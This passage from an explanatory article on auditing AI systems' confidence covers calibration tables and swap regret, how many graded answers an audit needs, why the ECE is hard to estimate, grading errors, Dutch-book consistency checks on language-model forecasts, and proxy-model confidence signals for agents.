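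The audit's expected value depends on how much doubt the user has. It peaks at 100 units when the programmer is two-thirds sure that "90%" means 75%, because acting on the number and ignoring it then look equally good. A programmer who already knows that "90%" means 75%, perhaps from months of tracking the system's mistakes, gains nothing from being told. Hu and Wu likewise expect that people who see enough forecasts and outcomes will work out what each number really means and stop taking it at face value.

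A programmer who fully trusts the stated 90% also expects to gain nothing from the audit, but loses 150 units by not reading it. The people an audit would help most may therefore be the least interested in it, which is a reason not to judge the value of audits by how many users ask for them.

These two ways of valuing information, by actual results and by prior expectation, go back at least to the Polish logician Janina Hosiasson. Torsell shows that in 1931 Hosiasson anticipated Good's result with two arguments about repeated bets. In the first, the bettor's probabilities match how often things happen, and more information never reduces actual winnings. In the second, the probabilities are only the bettor's beliefs, and more information never reduces expected winnings. A calibration table is useful because it replaces users' guesses about the system with observed frequencies, which moves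 them towards the first situation.

Skyrms's *The Value of Knowledge* spells out several conditions of Good's theorem. The user must revise their beliefs correctly and choose the best action, and the observation must not change the thing observed. Skyrms illustrates the last condition with an Abbott and Costello film in which Costello has to keep a match dry and checks that it is dry by lighting it. A confidence audit could fail in a similar way if the developer responded by changing how the system states its confidence, because the published table would then describe the system as it was before the change.

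The theorem also assumes that the user has exact probabilities. *Can free evidence be bad?* argues that the theorem does not extend to people with imprecise beliefs, such as someone who would say only that an answer is between 60% and 90% likely to be right. That probably describes most users of AI systems. The theorem therefore can't rule out that audits usually harm these users, though this doesn't show that they do.

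The information also has to be free. The 150 units are the most that the programmer should give up for the audit, counting both money and time spent reading it. One audit can serve many users, though, so it may be worthwhile even if it costs far more than any one of them would pay.

### Why a table serves more users than a verdict

If an auditor publishes only a pass or fail, some users lose under either verdict. Suppose the example system passes and everyone takes its confidence at face value. The users with L = 1 and L = 2 do well, but the programmer loses 150 units. If it fails and everyone ignores it, the programmer avoids that loss, but the user with L = 2 gives up 150 units and the user with L = 1 gives up 300. No choice of limit suits all three, but with the table each can get the best payoff that the system's numbers allow.

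*Comparison of Experiments* (Blackwell, 1951) defines one source of information as more informative than another if it lets people do at least as well in every decision problem. Blackwell proved that this holds whenever someone with the first source could reproduce the second, adding random noise if necessary. Anyone with the calibration table can calculate the ECE and check it against the limit, so the table is at least as good as the verdict for every rational user. QuantEcon's *Blackwell's Theorem on Comparing Experiments* also states the converse, that if one source is at least as good for everybody, the other can be generated from it. Nobody can rebuild the table from a pass or a fail, so the verdict must be worse for at least some users.

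A verdict can even lead a user to choose the wrong system. Suppose system A always states 82% and is right 78% of the time, while system B always states 99% and is right 85% of the time. If the limit on ECE is 0.10, A passes with 0.04 and B fails with 0.14. But a programmer who acts on 1,000 answers loses 100 units with A and gains 250 with B. B overstates its accuracy by much more, but its actual accuracy is still above the programmer's threshold for acting, while A's is below it.

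An auditor can make a simple verdict more useful by saying which users it applies to. Users who lose two to three times as much from a wrong answer as they gain from a right one can safely take the example system's confidence at face value, but those who lose four to eight times as much cannot. *Persuasive Prediction via Decision Calibration* (2025) develops a test of this kind, which checks predictions against the payoffs of a stated set of users. If a system comes close to passing, none of those users can lose much by taking its predictions at face value, although the guarantee weakens as they have more actions to choose from.

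Passing the test also rules out the possibility that some users would do better by acting as if their stakes were different, which can happen when a system fails. In the example, the programmer would end at 0 instead of −150 by acting as if a wrong answer lost 10 units instead of 4. People do this when they decide to be a bit more careful with an AI than its confidence suggests. It helps this programmer, but the user with L = 2 would lose 150 units by doing the same. The calibration table shows each user how much caution they need.

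Its disadvantage is that it needs enough graded answers at every level of confidence, where a verdict on the ECE needs only an overall figure. (Even the overall figure is harder to estimate than it looks.)

### Perfect calibration and zero regret

The last column of the payoff table gives each user's swap regret, which is the payoff they lose by taking stated confidence at face value instead of responding in the best way to each confidence level. The programmer loses 150 units, and the user with L = 2 loses nothing. It is a theorem that a system's stated confidence is perfectly calibrated exactly when no user who relies on it alone has any swap regret, whatever their stakes and available actions.

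The best a user can do with a system's confidence numbers is to read each one as the accuracy observed at that level and act accordingly. If the system is perfectly calibrated, each number already equals that accuracy, so the user can do no better than to take it at face value.

For the other half, suppose the system's stated confidence differs from its observed accuracy at some level. A user whose threshold falls between the two will make the wrong choice. The programmer's threshold falls between 75% and 90%, and the threshold of the user with L = 1.2 falls between 50% and 60%. A system can therefore avoid harming any possible user only if it has no such gaps.

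Gopalan and Hu prove this half using a different user, who must state a probability and loses the square of its distance from the outcome. This user repeats whatever confidence the system states, so their swap regret is the average squared gap between stated confidence and observed accuracy. For the example system this is 0.0175 per answer, which equals the reliability part of its Brier score. The reliability penalty therefore measures what this kind of user loses, but not what the programmer loses.

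The theorem comes from game theory. Foster and Vohra (1997), in *Calibrated Learning and Correlated Equilibrium*, studied two players who meet repeatedly, each forecasting the other's moves and choosing the best reply to the forecast. If both players' forecasts are calibrated, the pattern of play approaches a correlated equilibrium, in which neither player could gain by following a rule such as "whenever I would have played A, play B instead". The opponent's moves can stand for any uncertain outcome, including whether an AI's answer is right. Bairaktari, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Testable and Actionable Calibration for Full Swap Regret*, treat calibration, from a decision maker's point of view, as meaning that no such rule would have led to better decisions.

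Researchers usually define swap regret using rules that replace one action with another every time it occurs, as Hu, Schneider and Wu (2026) do in *Near-optimal Swap Regret Minimization for Convex Losses*. The definition used here is slightly stricter because it allows a different response to each level of confidence, even where the user originally took the same action. The user with L = 1.2 acts on all 1,000 answers and gains 230 units. Replacing "act" with "ignore" everywhere would reduce the gain to 0, so this user has no regret under the usual definition. Ignoring only the "60%" answers would raise the gain to 270, so the regret is 40 under the stricter definition. The theorem holds under both definitions because it covers every possible decision, and some other decision would expose the same miscalibration.

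### What "relying on the numbers alone" excludes

The theorem's guarantee covers only users who have no other information, or who ignore it. For example, the perfectly calibrated system that confuses minutes with hours puts 80% on every answer. A user with L = 2 who asks a mixture of questions is right to act on every answer, but one who asks only questions where it confuses the two loses 2 units each time they act. The theorem still holds, because it averages over all answers with the same confidence. A user who noticed the pattern and ignored those answers would no longer be relying on the numbers alone.

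Gopalan and Hu describe the same danger in medicine, where a predictor of disease can be calibrated over the whole population but badly wrong for the few patients with a certain medical history. One remedy is multicalibration, which requires the numbers to be accurate within each of many groups as well as overall. An auditor can check this by publishing separate calibration tables for different kinds of question, though this requires grading more answers. Users may also know things about a question that no table covers, as a doctor does after examining a patient, and the theorem does not guarantee that they will combine that knowledge well with the system's confidence.

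Zero regret also doesn't mean that the numbers are useful, because swap regret compares a user's payoff only with what the user could have gained from the same numbers. If the example system attached 65% to every answer, nobody relying on that figure alone would have any regret. But the user with L = 2, whose threshold is 67%, would ignore every answer and end with a payoff of 0, compared with a gain of 150 from the original, overconfident numbers.

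Finally, relying on the numbers alone means taking them at face value. Users who have learned that the system's "90%" means 75% no longer do this, and correcting the system can mislead them. Suppose the developer recalibrates the system without telling anyone, and it now shows 75%. A user with L = 2 who still subtracts 15 points will read this as 60%, ignore the answers and give up 150 units. A developer who corrects a system's confidence should announce the change, especially to users who already adjust for the old error.

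## How many graded answers does an audit need?

The payoff calculations so far assumed that the accuracies in the calibration table were exact. But an auditor who grades a sample of answers can only estimate each accuracy, and a wide margin of error can leave users unsure whether to act.

### Testing one confidence level

Suppose a system gives some of its answers 90% confidence. An auditor grades n of them, chosen at random, and finds that a share p are right. The usual 95% interval for the true accuracy is

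p ± 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n)

The audit contradicts the system's claim if this interval excludes 90%. The number of graded answers this takes depends mostly on how far the claim is from the truth:

| True accuracy of the "90%" answers | Graded answers for the interval to exclude 90% | Graded answers for an 80% chance of detection |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | about 60 | about 125 |
| 85% | about 200 | about 400 |
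| 88% | about 1,000 | about 2,100 |

The middle column gives the number of answers needed if the sample's accuracy matches the true accuracy. A real sample is as likely to come out a little better as a little worse, so an auditor who grades only that many answers has about an even chance of detecting the fault. Grading roughly twice as many raises the chance to 80%.

Users need to know whether the system's accuracy is above or below their own decision threshold. In the example system, 450 of the 600 answers marked 90% were right, which gives an interval from 71.5% to 78.5%. The programmer's threshold of 80% is above this interval, so the advice to ignore these answers is sound. Of the 400 answers marked 60%, half were right, which gives an interval from 45.1% to 54.9%. The user who loses 1.2 units from a wrong answer has a threshold of 54.5%, just inside this interval, so the audit doesn't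 quite establish whether accuracy is above or below that user's threshold.

An audit needs far more graded answers when the stakes are high. If a user's threshold is 99% and the true accuracy is 98.5%, it takes about 2,300 graded answers for the confidence interval to exclude 99%, and about 4,600 for an 80% chance of detecting the shortfall. Even 300 answers without a mistake show only that the accuracy is probably above 99%.

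These numbers apply to one confidence level. An auditor who wants 400 graded answers at each of ten levels needs 4,000, and doing the same for five groups of users takes 20,000. Testing more levels also makes a false alarm more likely. With ten separate 95% intervals, there is about a 40% chance that at least one will make a perfectly calibrated system look miscalibrated. The auditor should therefore use wider intervals and collect more answers to make up for the lost precision.

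An auditor can avoid some of this work by choosing the sample well. Because each answer's confidence is visible before grading, the auditor can pick 400 answers from each confidence level instead of waiting for rare levels to turn up. Sampling by user group helps in the same way. *The Verification Tax* (Wang, 2026) calculates that auditing calibration for a group that makes up 5% of users takes 20 times as many graded answers as auditing it for everyone. That figure applies when the auditor samples all users at random, and an auditor who can find the group's questions in advance avoids most of the extra grading.

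Repeated answers to the same question add less evidence than their number suggests. In Sánchez's test of document search, GPT-5.6 Sol gave 118 answers with at least 90% confidence, and 81% were right. If all 118 were independent, the interval around that accuracy would run from 74% to 88%. But they came from only 41 questions, and a model that misreads a document once may well misread it again. At worst, the answers carry about as much information as 41 independent ones, which would widen the interval to between 69% and 93%. Both intervals include 86%, the accuracy at which a user who loses six times as much from a wrong answer as they gain from a right one would break even, so the loss calculated earlier for that user might not recur with new questions.

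### Better systems are harder to audit

As a system makes fewer mistakes, the gaps worth detecting get smaller too. A calibration error of 0.02 hardly matters in a system that is wrong 30% of the time, but it is a serious fault in one that is wrong 1% of the time. According to Wang, the smallest calibration error that n graded answers can resolve is roughly

(L × ε / n)^(1/3)

Here ε is the share of answers that are wrong, and L (not the loss from a wrong answer) limits how fast the gap between confidence and accuracy can change as confidence rises. With L = 1, an audit needs about 1/ε² graded answers to resolve a calibration error as large as the error rate. That is 400 answers for a system that is wrong 5% of the time and 10,000 for one that is wrong 1% of the time.

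The formula leaves out a constant factor, so its results are approximate, but they suggest caution about published rankings. For the 200 private questions that ffrench-Constant and colleagues used, it gives about 0.10. The ECEs of GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview differed by about 0.02, so the test can't show which of the three is best calibrated, though Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite was clearly worse.

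Accuracy is much easier to measure than calibration. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam with about 14,000 questions, Wang puts the smallest detectable difference in accuracy at 0.006. The corresponding figure for calibration is about 0.022 if L is 1. An exam large enough to rank models by accuracy may therefore be too small to rank them by calibration.

### Why the ECE is hard to estimate

A chatbot that states its confidence only in multiples of 10% is fairly easy to audit, because many answers share each level. Token probabilities are harder to audit because a value such as 0.8731 may occur only once in a sample, in which case the observed accuracy at that value is either 0% or 100%.

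Bairaktari and colleagues describe a perfectly calibrated system whose confidence can take any value between one third and two thirds. In any sample, every answer has its own confidence level, so each level appears badly miscalibrated. Computing the ECE directly gives about 0.48, although the true value is zero, and grading more answers doesn't bring it down.

The usual remedy is to group similar confidence values into bins, such as 80% to 90%, but errors within a bin can cancel out. If answers with 81% confidence are right 91% of the time, and an equal number with 89% confidence are right 79% of the time, the bin's average confidence and accuracy are both 85%. The bin looks perfectly calibrated, but a user who acts only on answers with at least 85% confidence will act on the less accurate half.

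Narrower bins reduce this problem and create another, because each then holds few answers. Take a perfectly calibrated system and 200 graded answers, spread evenly over ten bins. Where accuracy is around 80%, chance alone moves the result for a bin of 20 answers by about 7 percentage points on average. The estimated ECE is then about 0.07 instead of zero, as high as the figures for the best models on the private questions. (Each model answered those questions three times, which would reduce the effect somewhat.)

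No choice of bins fully solves this. Chatterjee and Barber (2026), in *A Ranking Approach for Measuring Calibration*, restate a known result about the squared form of the ECE, which averages the squares of the gaps. If a system's confidence can take any value around 50%, then whatever method an auditor uses and however many answers are graded, there is some pattern of right and wrong answers for which the estimate will be off by at least 0.125 on average.

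An auditor can get round the result by assuming that accuracy doesn't vary wildly with confidence. Ciosek, Felicioni and colleagues (2025) show in *Measuring Uncertainty Calibration* that adding a little random noise to each confidence value guarantees this. In their tests the noise hardly affected how well the values separated the two classes. Even so, certifying the calibration error to within about 0.02 took around 10 million graded examples, and the researchers know of no certified method that needs fewer. The ordinary binned estimate did very well on three of their four artificial examples, but on the fourth its error stayed large however much data they used. An auditor would not know in advance which kind of case they had.

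### A measure that is easy to estimate but misses large losses

Rossellini, Soloff and colleagues (2025), in *Can a calibration metric be both testable and actionable?*, say that a measure of calibration should be both. It is testable if an auditor can estimate it reliably from a finite sample, and actionable if a low value limits what users can lose by taking a system's stated confidence at face value. The ECE is actionable because it limits the loss per decision, but it isn't testable when confidence varies continuously.

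Distance from calibration is the smallest average change to a system's stated confidence that would make the system perfectly calibrated. Auditors can estimate it well, and grading four times as many answers halves the error. But Rossellini and colleagues show with a small example why it doesn't protect users.

For example, an AI system might answer 1,000 questions and get 750 right, stating 74.9% confidence in each right answer and 75.1% in each wrong one. Changing every figure to 75%, a shift of 0.1 percentage points, would make it perfectly calibrated, so its distance from calibration is at most 0.001.

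Now take a user who loses 3 units from a wrong answer and gains 1 from a right one, and whose threshold is therefore 75%. This user acts on the answers marked 75.1%, all of which are wrong, and loses 750 units. Acting only on the answers marked 74.9% would have gained 750. The user has missed out on 1,500 units because of a fault that barely registers as distance. The ECE does register it:

ECE = 0.75 × (1 − 0.749) + 0.25 × (0.751 − 0) = 0.376

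A tiny change in confidence can change a decision if it crosses a threshold, but it has little effect on distance from calibration wherever it occurs.

### Judging users by sensible rules

The best rule in that example was to act on the lower confidence and ignore the higher, which nobody would do without having seen the results. Rossellini and colleagues argue that comparing users with such rules is unrealistic, since no one takes an umbrella only when the chance of rain is between 20% and 50%. They propose comparing users with monotone rules, under which anyone who acts at one level of confidence also acts at every higher level.

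Cutoff Calibration Error measures calibration over ranges of confidence instead of at single values. For each range, it takes the number of right answers, subtracts the number that the stated confidence implied, and divides the difference by the total number of answers in the sample. The error is the largest result for any range, ignoring the sign.

In the example system, 540 of the answers marked 90% should have been right, but 450 were, a shortfall of 90. The answers marked 60% had a shortfall of 40. A range that covers both levels has a shortfall of 130 out of 1,000 answers, so the measure is 0.13. This equals the ECE because the system is overconfident at both levels. If it had been overconfident at one level and underconfident at the other, the errors would have partly cancelled in a range covering both, and the largest result would have come from a single level.

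If payoffs are scaled so that the losses from the two possible mistakes add up to 1, someone who takes the numbers at face value loses at most twice the Cutoff Calibration Error per decision, compared with the best monotone rule. In the 74.9% and 75.1% example, the measure is about 0.19, so an auditor would notice the fault. The user in that example lost 750 units, but would have broken even by acting on every answer or on none, both of which are monotone rules.

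The measure needs no bins, and its estimation error also halves when the number of answers quadruples. For a perfectly calibrated system with an accuracy of about 80%, a random-walk calculation suggests that chance alone would produce a value of around 0.02 in a sample of 1,000 answers. Rossellini and colleagues prove a much more conservative guarantee, which holds for any system but requires about 200,000 graded answers to be 95% sure that the estimate is within 0.05 of the true value.

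Bairaktari and colleagues object that the choice of monotone rules is somewhat arbitrary and misses some faults. Chatterjee and Barber, for another purpose, give an example of such a fault. Between 20% and 80% confidence, the system's accuracy alternates between 20 percentage points above and 20 below its stated confidence, switching every 1.2 points. The ECE is 0.2, but the Cutoff Calibration Error is only 0.004 because the differences cancel over any wide range. This pattern would be strange in a well-behaved forecasting model, but it is easier to imagine in a chatbot that says "90%" out of habit and "92%" only when it has worked something out.

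*Efficient Calibration for Decision Making* (2025) shows that an audit needs more graded answers when the auditor compares users against a wider variety of rules. Monotone rules need comparatively few because they amount to choosing a single cut-off. If the auditor includes every conceivable rule, no number of graded answers is enough.

### Rounding before acting

The Calibration Decision Loss, which Hu and Wu introduced in 2024, does count every rule. It is the largest swap regret any user could incur by taking the stated confidence at face value, when payoffs lie between 0 and 1. It always lies between the ECE squared and twice the ECE.

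The Calibration Decision Loss can be well below the ECE because no single user suffers from every error. In the example system, the users who lose the most have a threshold just under 90%. They are harmed by acting on the answers marked 90%, but the overconfidence at 60% doesn't affect them. Hu and Wu derived a formula that gives this system a Calibration Decision Loss between 0.09 and 0.18.

This measure describes what an auditor wants to know, but it has the same weakness as the ECE when confidence varies continuously. Bairaktari and colleagues prove that this weakness is unavoidable, because no measure can both limit the losses of everyone who takes exact numbers at face value and approach zero on large samples from a perfectly calibrated system.

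Their solution, in May 2026, was to have users round the confidence to a coarse grid and act on the rounded figure. The new measure, Soft-Binned Calibration Decision Loss, is roughly the Calibration Decision Loss of the rounded numbers. The auditor tries grids of halves, quarters, eighths and so on, and picks the one that best balances the error from rounding against the calibration error that remains. If the result is 0.10, users should round to sixteenths, and none of them can then lose more than 0.40 per decision compared with any other decision rule, however unusual.

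The practical gain is in how fast the estimate improves:

| Measure (for continuous confidence) | Whose losses a low value limits | Graded answers needed to halve the estimation error |
|---|---|---|
| Calibration Decision Loss | everyone who takes the numbers at face value | no number is enough |
| Distance from calibration | nobody | 4 times as many |
| Cutoff Calibration Error | face-value users, compared with monotone rules | 4 times as many |
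| Binned ECE | everyone who rounds to the bins | 8 times as many |
| Soft-Binned Calibration Decision Loss | everyone who rounds to the grid | slightly over 4 times as many |

Making an estimate ten times as precise takes about 1,000 times as many answers with the binned ECE and somewhat more than 100 times as many with the new measure. Bairaktari and colleagues prove that no measure with the same guarantee can do much better. In their experiments, the new measure still tracked users' losses when the best rule wasn't monotone, but Cutoff Calibration Error did not. The guarantee depends on users rounding as instructed, though a chatbot that states only a few levels of confidence has in effect done the rounding for them.

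With rankECE, Chatterjee and Barber's measure from September 2026, the auditor doesn't have to choose a grid. The auditor sorts the answers by confidence, scores each one 1 if right or 0 if wrong, and subtracts the stated confidence to get its error. The auditor then multiplies each answer's error by its neighbour's, adds up the products and divides by the number of answers. Neighbours have almost the same confidence, so if the system is calibrated there, positive and negative products balance out. If it is overconfident by 10 points, both errors average −0.1 and their product averages 0.01. rankECE therefore estimates the squared form of the ECE.

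Chatterjee and Barber drew samples of 100 to 10,000 Amazon reviews from a pool of 50,000. For all four models they tested, rankECE came closer than binned estimates to the value for the whole pool. It can still miss a fault that alternates too fast for the sample to show, and it is not very sensitive to small, steady errors. With 1,000 graded answers and an accuracy near 80%, their test would typically detect only overconfidence of about 9 points or more, whereas comparing average confidence with overall accuracy would reveal a steady error of 3 or 4 points. An auditor would do well to use both methods.

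### When the questions differ from real use

Every margin of error above assumes that the graded answers are a random sample of the answers people will rely on. If they aren't, grading more answers chosen the same way shrinks the margin of error but doesn't correct the bias in the estimate.

Suppose a system's "90%" answers are right 95% of the time when it looks up a fact and 60% of the time when it does a calculation. If 80% of the test questions are look-ups and the rest are calculations, the measured accuracy is 88%, with a margin of error under 1 point for 10,000 graded answers. But users who ask for calculations 80% of the time get an accuracy of 67%, and they couldn't learn this from any statistic calculated from the pooled results. Differences of this size occurred between the same models' results on easy and hard questions.

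Test questions also tend to be easy to grade. Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues (2026), in *TheoPhysEval*, asked physicists for 50 unpublished research problems and kept those that AI could solve, because they wanted problems typical of research in the field. But every problem needed an answer that a computer could check, which is easier to provide in some branches of physics than in others, and the organisers mostly invited experts they knew. They note that calculating an answer is only one part of a physicist's work. A calibration table made from such problems would provide little information about an AI's confidence when it advises on which problem to study.

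A sample can also stop being representative over time. Wang estimates how long an audit stays valid by dividing the error users can tolerate by how fast calibration drifts. If users need figures accurate to within 2 points and calibration drifts by half a point a month, they need a new audit after four months.

### When the answer key is wrong

Grading more answers doesn't correct the error from a grader that rejects right answers, as the grader in Sánchez's test did. If a system is right on exactly 90% of its "90%" answers and the grader rejects 5% of the right ones, the observed accuracy is 85.5%. With a few hundred graded answers, an auditor would confidently report a fault in a perfectly calibrated system.

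Grading errors matter most when the system rarely makes mistakes. Chandra and colleagues at first thought that GPT-6 Astra had failed several problems that it had solved. After checking with the experts who wrote the problems, they found subtle errors in the experts' own solutions. Once these were corrected, Astra had the right answer to 49 of the 50 problems. In a 50-problem test, each correct answer marked wrong lowers the measured accuracy by 2 percentage points.

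Ansari, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?*, had physicists examine the apparent errors on six widely used sets of physics questions. Of the 308 errors they classified, 194 came from a faulty question or answer key and 95 from a grader that rejected a right answer. The other 19 were the model's own mistakes. In one case, the automatic grader gave no credit for a rope tension of P/(3√6), although it equals the key's answer of √6P/18. After the experts removed faulty questions and corrected the grading, GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the physics part of Humanity's Last Exam rose from 47% to 79%. If the model had stated an average confidence of 85%, these corrections would have reduced its apparent overconfidence from 38 points to 6.

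Checking only the answers marked wrong introduces a bias, because it misses wrong answers that happen to match a wrong key. For four of the six sets, the physicists looked only at questions on which every attempt by GPT-5.6 Sol had been marked wrong. An auditor should therefore have experts recheck a random sample of the answers marked right as well. Suppose 80% of the answers given with 90% confidence are marked right, and the experts find that 1% of these are wrong, while 40% of those marked wrong are right. The corrected accuracy is 0.80 × 0.99 + 0.20 × 0.40, or about 87%, so most of the apparent overconfidence disappears. The auditor needs to make this correction separately for each confidence level, because right answers marked wrong due to a faulty key are likely to be more common among the confident ones.

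## Can confidence be checked when nobody can grade the answers?

An auditor can compare an AI's confidence with even a faulty answer key, but some questions have no key. They may be too hard for any expert the auditor can find, or they may be about the future, such as whether a bridge will last fifty years. The auditor then can't calculate how often the system's "90%" answers are right and has to look for other evidence of miscalibration.

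### Do the probabilities fit together?

An auditor can find inconsistencies in an AI system's stated confidence from its numbers alone. Suppose the system gives a 50% chance that a bill will pass by June and, in a separate chat, a 60% chance that it won't. Exactly one of these will happen, so the probabilities should add up to 100%, but they add up to 110%.

Anyone who could bet against the AI at these odds would be sure to profit. They could charge it 50 cents for a ticket that pays $1 if the bill passes and 60 cents for one that pays $1 if it doesn't. They would collect $1.10 and pay out $1 whatever happened. Economists call this arbitrage, and philosophers call it a Dutch book. The Italian statistician Bruno de Finetti proved that a finite set of probabilities rules out a Dutch book exactly when a single probability distribution could have produced them all. Andrews (2026) points out in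 *Revealed Rationality* that a model whose probabilities allow no guaranteed profit has therefore passed every consistency test that anyone could apply to the same numbers.

The profit also sets a minimum for the error. The two tickets have a total stake of $2, so the bettor makes 5 cents per dollar staked, and at least one of the AI's figures must be off from the true probability by at least 5 percentage points. Andrews and Sarkar (2026) show in *Dutch Books for Language Models* that, for any set of linked claims, the largest guaranteed profit per dollar staked equals the smallest error that the least accurate figure could have.

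If the AI made the same mistake about 1,000 bills, the auditor could calculate a minimum for its ECE without knowing what happened to any of the bills. Exactly half of the 2,000 statements would be true, but the AI's average confidence in them would be 55%, so the ECE would be at least 0.05.

A consistency check can't show which figure is wrong when it fails, or that any figure is right when it passes. Suppose an AI assesses 1,000 new compounds and gives each a 90% chance of being safe and a 10% chance of being unsafe. For any two compounds, it gives an 81% chance that both are safe, 18% that exactly one is and 1% that neither is. These probabilities are consistent with one another, so they would pass the check even if only 600 of the compounds were safe, which would make the AI 30 points overconfident. In that case, a user who gains 1 unit from each safe compound and loses 4 from each unsafe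 one would lose an average of 1 unit per compound used.

### Are consistent forecasters more accurate?

Consistency would still be useful to an auditor if it usually went along with accuracy. Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024), in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, tested this with ten checks. They took forecasting questions, had a language model write logically related ones, and put each question to the forecaster separately. They then calculated the profit that a bettor could guarantee. For a claim with probability p whose negation has probability q, this is

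profit = −2 log(√(p(1 − q)) + √((1 − p)q))

In the formula, the AI changes its odds as people bet, since otherwise the profit would have no limit. The result is zero when p and q add up to 1, and about 0.01 for the 50% and 60% in the example. The sum of 89% and 1% is also 10 points away from 100%, but the result is about 0.06 because the formula weights errors near certainty more heavily. Paleka and colleagues counted a profit of 0.01 or more as a failure.

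Their forecasters used eight models, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1-mini, some with step-by-step reasoning and some without. The questions came from prediction websites or news articles, and all had known outcomes from mid-2024. The table gives the correlation between a forecaster's inconsistency and its Brier score, so a high positive figure means that more inconsistent forecasters tended to be less accurate.

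| Check | What the probabilities must satisfy | Prediction websites | News articles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negation | P(A) + P(not A) = 1 | 0.60 | −0.36 |
| Consequence | P(A) is at most P(B), if A implies B | 0.51 | 0.21 |
| Or | P(A or B) is at least the larger of P(A) and P(B), and at most their sum | 0.14 | −0.24 |
| Conditional | P(A) × P(B given A) = P(A and B) | 0.92 | 0.71 |
| All ten checks | | 0.62 | 0.49 |

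The choice of check matters. The conditional check predicted accuracy better than the models' scores on a general knowledge exam, whose correlations with accuracy were 0.55 and 0.38. The simple negation check was unreliable, although o1-mini failed it on more than half of the questions. These correlations are uncertain because there were so few forecasters, and they arise partly because better models do better at everything. They also compare the accuracy of different forecasters, while a user wants to know how often one forecaster is right when it says "90%".

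Paleka and colleagues then tried to improve a forecaster by making it more consistent. For each question, a program also asked GPT-4o-mini some related questions and replaced its forecast with a figure that removed any contradiction between the answers. For example, if the model gave 70% to a claim and 40% to the same claim in other words, the program would settle on 55.5%. The forecasts became more consistent on the checks the program used, but neither their consistency on other checks nor their accuracy reliably improved.

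A developer could train an AI to pass consistency checks without making its confidence any more trustworthy. A forecaster that assigns 50% to everything passes seven of the ten checks. Training a model on the outcomes of forecasts may work better. Andrews cites an experiment in which this also made the model more consistent, though nobody had trained it for consistency.

Andrews and Sarkar repeated the comparison in September 2026 with 15 newer models, including Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. Each model gave probabilities for 14 overlapping statements about a stock's return on the next trading day. The average guaranteed profit ranged from 0.2% of the stakes for GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, to 20% for Mistral Small 3.2. The Brier scores differed much less, from 0.197 to 0.216, but the models ranked very similarly on both measures, with a correlation of 0.91. Some of this agreement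 could be spurious, because several models may have memorized the actual returns in training, which would make them both accurate and consistent.

The result of a consistency check also depends on how the auditor asks. When Andrews and Sarkar asked GPT-OSS-120B about all 14 statements in one message, the inconsistency almost disappeared. When they asked about each statement separately and added an offhand remark from the user, such as a gut feeling that the probability was around 70%, the inconsistency could grow about tenfold. Most users ask one question at a time, so an auditor should do the same.

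Extreme confidence can hide inconsistency too. Matta, Naphade and Zou (2026), in *Rethinking Uncertainty Evaluation in Large Language Models*, used questions with two steps, like "Where was the author of *Frankenstein* born?" A model shouldn't be more confident about the whole question than about the birthplace of Mary Shelley. The percentages that one Qwen model stated broke this rule on only 4.9% of questions. When Matta and colleagues instead measured its confidence by how often 16 attempts at a question agreed, it broke the rule on 31%. (Chance differences between the attempts probably explain some of these cases.)

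But on a separate set of factual questions, the stated percentages were much worse calibrated, with a root-mean-square error of 0.78 against 0.25 for the other. The model gave nearly 100% for almost everything, which left little room for inconsistency.

### Waiting for the outcome

If the answers are forecasts, the auditor can record them with their stated confidence and fill in a calibration table once the outcomes are known. If the forecasts came true clearly less often than the stated confidence implied, that proves the system was overconfident, just as it would with an answer key. A good result shows only that the system was well calibrated on the kinds of forecast that have already come due.

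Testing on past events would avoid the wait, but the model may have learned what happened. Paleka and colleagues note that this is hard to rule out when nobody outside the company knows what is in the training data. Some questions also lack useful past cases, as pandemic forecasts largely did before 2020. Andrews and Sarkar dealt with the first problem for GPT-OSS-120B by choosing only dates after its release, but they could not do this for all the newer models.

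With long-range forecasts, the system's calibration may drift before the results arrive. Paleka and colleagues published 900 questions and GPT-4o's forecasts for a sample of consistency checks built from them. The questions resolve by 2028, when GPT-4o will be four years old.

Consistency checks can give warning before the outcomes are known. Andrews and Sarkar asked for forecasts of a stock's return on a single day two, five and ten years ahead. The guaranteed profit from betting against these forecasts was between 0.7% and 0.8% of the stakes, compared with 0.2% for next-day forecasts. The distant forecasts were therefore less consistent, although this doesn't show how well calibrated they were.

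Forecasts that come due together may also provide less evidence than the same number of independent forecasts. If an AI predicts that 100 shares will rise tomorrow and the whole market falls, it has made closer to one mistake than 100. Andrews and Sarkar spread their 100 cases over 50 dates and calculated margins of error by date.

Some forecasts can't be checked because they depend on something that never happens. An AI may give a 90% chance that a new policy would reduce unemployment, but if the government doesn't adopt it, nobody will find out whether it would have. If governments mostly adopt policies that the AI rates highly, the auditor will also have few results for policies that the AI rates poorly.

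Auditors can occasionally check confidence against statistics instead of the actual outcome. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (2026) includes a task in which a model estimates the age at which a person will die, given their sex and a minimum age, and gives its confidence that the estimate is within a certain number of years of the actual age. An auditor could compare that confidence with mortality tables right away.

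### A second model's probabilities

An auditor can also use a second AI model to estimate how likely the first one's answer is to be right. Zhao, Pandey and Misra (2026), in *Proxy Confidence*, applied this to agents that act by sending instructions to software, for example to refund a customer or search a database. Such an instruction can be wrong without causing an error message. Companies usually hide these agents' token probabilities, so Zhao and colleagues read those of a smaller open model.

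The second model sees the user's request, a description of the available tools and the action that the agent proposes. It needs no extra training. Zhao and colleagues calculated four signals from its token probabilities:

- The verdict is the probability of "yes" when the model has to say whether the action is correct.
- Teacher forcing measures how probable the model finds the values that the agent filled in, such as the amount of a refund.
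- Request-PMI (pointwise mutual information) measures how much more probable those values become when the model can see the request.
- Tool-choice competition measures whether the model prefers the agent's tool to similar ones.

Request-PMI corrects for values that are common whatever the user wants. Suppose the second model gives a $10 refund a probability of 60% with the request and 50% without it. The request raises the probability only slightly, so the score is log(0.6/0.5), or about 0.2. A $37.42 refund might have a probability of 30% with the request and 0.1% without it. Its score is log(0.3/0.001), or about 5.7, which suggests that the agent took the amount from the request.

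Zhao and colleagues tested whether the signals could detect wrong actions, using tasks that a computer could grade. The table compares the AUC of the best single signal with that of the agent's stated confidence.

| Task | Second model | Agent's stated confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Hard programming problems | 0.825 | 0.598 |
| Operating everyday apps (AppWorld) | 0.894 | 0.788 |
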